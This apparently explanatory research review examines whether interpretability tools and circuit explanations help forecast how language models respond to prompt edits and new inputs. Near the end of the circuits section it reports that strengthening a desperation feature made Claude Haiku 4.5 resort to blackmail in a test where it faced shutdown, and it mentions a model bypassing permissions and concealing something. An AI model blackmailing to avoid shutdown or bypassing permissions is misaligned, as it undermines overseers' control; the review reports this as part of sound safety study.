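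With 30 responses, the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it only if the rate moved by 15 points or less. They excluded edits that fell in between.

Each item in the trial is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought those edits were worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims about behaviours with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B.

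A predictor reads the transcript and the claim, and gives a probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations, the values inside the model as it processes the transcript. There were three such tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at each position the predictor selects.
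- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each selected position, with a short label for each.

The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
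|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. No tool helped Opus on Qwen3-8B either. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and positions, Opus's AUROC on Gemma differed from its score with the transcript alone by between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and the result stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they put back all the claims they had filtered out.

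### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did take the tools into account. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims when it had a tool, sometimes for good reasons. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, the predictor's estimate was 50%. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 25%. This change was in the right direction, because Gemma kept recommending a model that couldn't generate text.

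In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor identified this from the transcript and gave a 56% probability that changing the default would matter. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had picked a celebrity. The predictor lowered its estimate to 32% and got the answer wrong.

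Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools rarely reveal what causes what. Their outputs usually mention both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changes, but a reader can already see both in the transcript. The researchers checked the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found the causal link stated explicitly for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001.

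When a tool changed Opus's answer, the change was usually towards predicting no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. A test of mostly ineffective edits would have made this tool look useful, just as always predicting "nothing changes" can score well on a set of ablations.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier trials, in which researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In those trials, a predictor could look for a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In the CHIVE trial, the cause was usually already in the prompt but was hard to distinguish from everything else there.

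This is good evidence against relying on these tools to find the causes of ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't test circuit explanations. No predictor received a circuit, and every question was about an edit to the prompt rather than a change inside the model. Unlike a circuit explanation, a list of active features doesn't describe how one part of the model affects another. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering causal links may require access to the model's weights or circuits, though current tools may instead be missing links that are present in the activations. They didn't let predictors patch or steer the model, because that would come close to running the experiment being predicted.

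It is also unclear how high a score was possible, because some results may be unpredictable without running the edit. In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and that researchers mainly need these tools when no clean experiment exists. Anthropic often uses them to judge what a model believed, for example whether it knew that it was concealing something. Such judgements can be useful even if they don't help anyone predict the effect of an edit, but they often imply a claim about what the model would have done if it had believed something else. Learning that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought the bypass illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until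 the tools do better in trials like this one.

### Telling similar features apart

A smaller trial in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) did give the predictor information about connections. It used features from cross-layer transcoders, the kind that appear in attribution graphs. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", several of its active features seem to represent green. Two of them respond to similar text and directly promote similar output words, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red" while suppressing the other does nothing.

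The features that each one influences explain the difference. The ineffective feature mostly influences features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, while the effective one influences features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggests that the ineffective feature should matter when the question is about codes. When the researchers suppressed it and asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

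To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, suppressing just one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, with different amounts of information. If the right feature came in place r out of n, its normalized rank was

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

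This is 0 for first place and 1 for last place, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text, plus output words it favours | 0.446 |
| That text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Information about connections helped only modestly. In a group of four, guessing would rank the right feature 2.5 on average. A normalized rank of 0.457 corresponds to a rank of 2.4, and 0.355 to 2.1.

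Ten groups is also a small sample. If the groups count equally, moving the right feature from last place to first in a single group would improve the average by 0.1, which is about the whole difference between the top and bottom rows. The researchers had chosen features that look alike in the usual descriptions, so it is unsurprising that those descriptions did little better than chance. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, comparing it to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

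The researchers also tried the method on a safety problem. Only one of several features related to desperation had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. When they strengthened that feature in Claude Haiku 4.5, the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown. Strengthening the other features had no effect.

The two trials tested different kinds of prediction, so their results don't show that connections are more useful than activations. Anthropic's predictor had to identify which feature would change an answer, and a connection to a "say green" feature is nearly direct evidence about that. CHIVE's predictors had to predict how a change in wording would affect a whole response. Nobody has shown that lists of connections would help with CHIVE's task.

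### Predicting without explaining

A forecaster can predict well without having an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own responses to edited prompts, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims about its own. The models learned only to answer "Yes" or "No". On claims from new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training.

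When Karvonen and colleagues restored the claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. This advantage came mainly from behaviours whose causes the investigators had described only vaguely.

The models don't seem to have predicted themselves by consulting their own internal states. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama-3.1-8B. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that they learned regularities in behaviour that any observer could pick up from enough examples. Mayne and colleagues had concluded the opposite because models' explanations of themselves worked better than explanations by other models, but they studied written explanations of simple decisions.

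Interventions inside a network can also be predictable this way. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* describes a forecasting test on synthetic networks with 24 parts, some of which interact. The experimenter didn't run the held-out interventions until the predictor was final, so the results couldn't influence it. The table shows the average error of three predictors, overall and on a smaller set of pairs chosen because their parts interact.

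| Predictor | All held-out interventions | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the effects of removing each part alone | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Learned from single removals only | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Learned from single removals and some pairs | 0.027 | 0.028 |

Simple addition was by far the best overall, because most pairs of parts in these networks don't interact, but it was the worst on the pairs that do. Choosing a predictor by the first column alone would therefore mean choosing one that fails where the structure of the network matters. Oddly, the predictor trained without any pairs did best on the interacting ones. It can't have learned from pairs how their parts interact, so low error on a hard set of cases doesn't prove understanding either.

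The forecasts had some practical value in a further experiment, where a program had to choose which of six pairs would do the least damage when switched off. On a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 the worst, random choices averaged 0.38, those based on simple addition 0.29, and those based on the learned predictor 0.26. The learned predictor did much better than addition when the choice involved redundant parts (0.01 compared with 0.33) but worse on ordinary pairs (0.21 compared with 0.01).

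Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's oracle, these predictors don't explain how the network works. To find out whether an explanation made a difference to a forecast, we need to compare forecasts made with and without it.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation should be especially useful where past behaviour is a poor guide, such as on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including indirect object identification. They tried to predict whether the model would answer a new input correctly.

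For the sentence task, their most successful method uses distributed alignment search on sentences of a familiar kind to locate the internal values that carry the position of the right name. They then copy these values from the run on a new sentence into runs on several old sentences that the model completed correctly. If the model then tends to choose the name in the corresponding position, the new sentence has probably produced a proper position signal, and they predict that the model completes it correctly.

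They compared this with two methods that don't require knowing the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence in its answer, and the other trains a small classifier on internal values from the end of the prompt, a standard location. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The mechanism-based method still separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The best version of the confidence score reached 0.767, and the classifier reached 0.607.

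The mechanism-based method came first in eight of ten such changes to the five tasks, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond the shared format, confidence scored slightly higher than the mechanism-based method (0.810 compared with 0.785).

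This is some of the best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps with prediction, because the comparison methods had access to the same model and did worse. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what the model will output when it is wrong. It also has to run the model on the new input, which makes this an easier test than forecasting from a written explanation.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) predicts success at this task. Sets of internal values with higher IIA were generally better at predicting whether answers were right, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some values in early layers had high IIA but were still poor predictors on new inputs, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. When two mappings have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest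 preferring the one that predicts better.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tried to predict failures from circuits without checking individual answers. Sun reasoned that a model that has really learned a task should use the same circuit for every version of it. Sun estimated how important each connection in Gemma-2-2B is for 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each pairing of number lengths from one to eight digits. The rank correlation between the importances for two kinds of problem then measures how similar their circuits are.

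The model used noticeably different circuits for addition depending on whether the longer number came first or second, even though the order doesn't change the answer. Its accuracy was 62% when adding a two-digit number to a seven-digit one and 43% with the order reversed. The length of the sum wouldn't have predicted this gap, since both versions contain the same number of digits. But the difference in circuits doesn't show which order will be worse, and Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same kinds of problem, so the finding is a correlation rather than a forecast.

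A second experiment shows that an analyst also has to know the task. Sun gave another small model, phi-1.5, logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses make no difference to the answer, but the model used different circuits when Sun added parentheses, and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions with "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its performance was steady. Because the circuits differed in both cases, Sun had to know when a correct algorithm would treat parentheses differently to tell the cases apart.

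### Choosing what to compare with

In these trials, the uplift over a baseline is more informative than the raw score. A predictor with a sparse autoencoder reaches an AUROC of 0.81, but the transcript alone also gives 0.81, so the score isn't evidence that the autoencoder helped. Raw scores on common tests of features can mislead in the same way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

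The uplift depends on the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations of their own behaviour and gave these to five other models. The explanations helped the weakest predictors, which had more to learn, but made the strongest ones worse. The strong predictors had already been doing well from the transcript alone, and the trained models often described specific edits confidently but wrongly. A trial with only weak predictors would have shown the explanations to be useful.

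Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, as Mayne and colleagues do, makes different baselines easier to compare, but the result is unstable when the baseline is high. From a baseline of 98%, a change of one percentage point is a normalized gain or loss of 50%. With a few hundred questions, a change that small could easily happen by chance, so it is better to use questions that the baseline often gets wrong.

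A predictor without any explanation is also not always the right comparison, because extra text could change a predictor's answers even if it contained nothing specific to the model. CHIVE's tools, for example, made Opus more inclined to predict no effect. Mayne and colleagues addressed this by comparing self-explanations with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. In the experiments on synthetic networks, the experimenter trained a second predictor on the same measured effects but assigned them to the wrong pairs of parts. Its average error was 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the predictor with the correct assignments, so accuracy depended on matching each effect to the right intervention.

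Researchers could test a circuit explanation in the same way. For the sentence task, one group of predictors could receive Wang and colleagues' account of the 26 heads, and another the same account with the heads' roles shuffled. Both groups would forecast the results of patches nobody had run, including enough patches that change the model's answer. If the first group did no better than the second, the description of what each head does would not have improved its forecasts, even if the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well.
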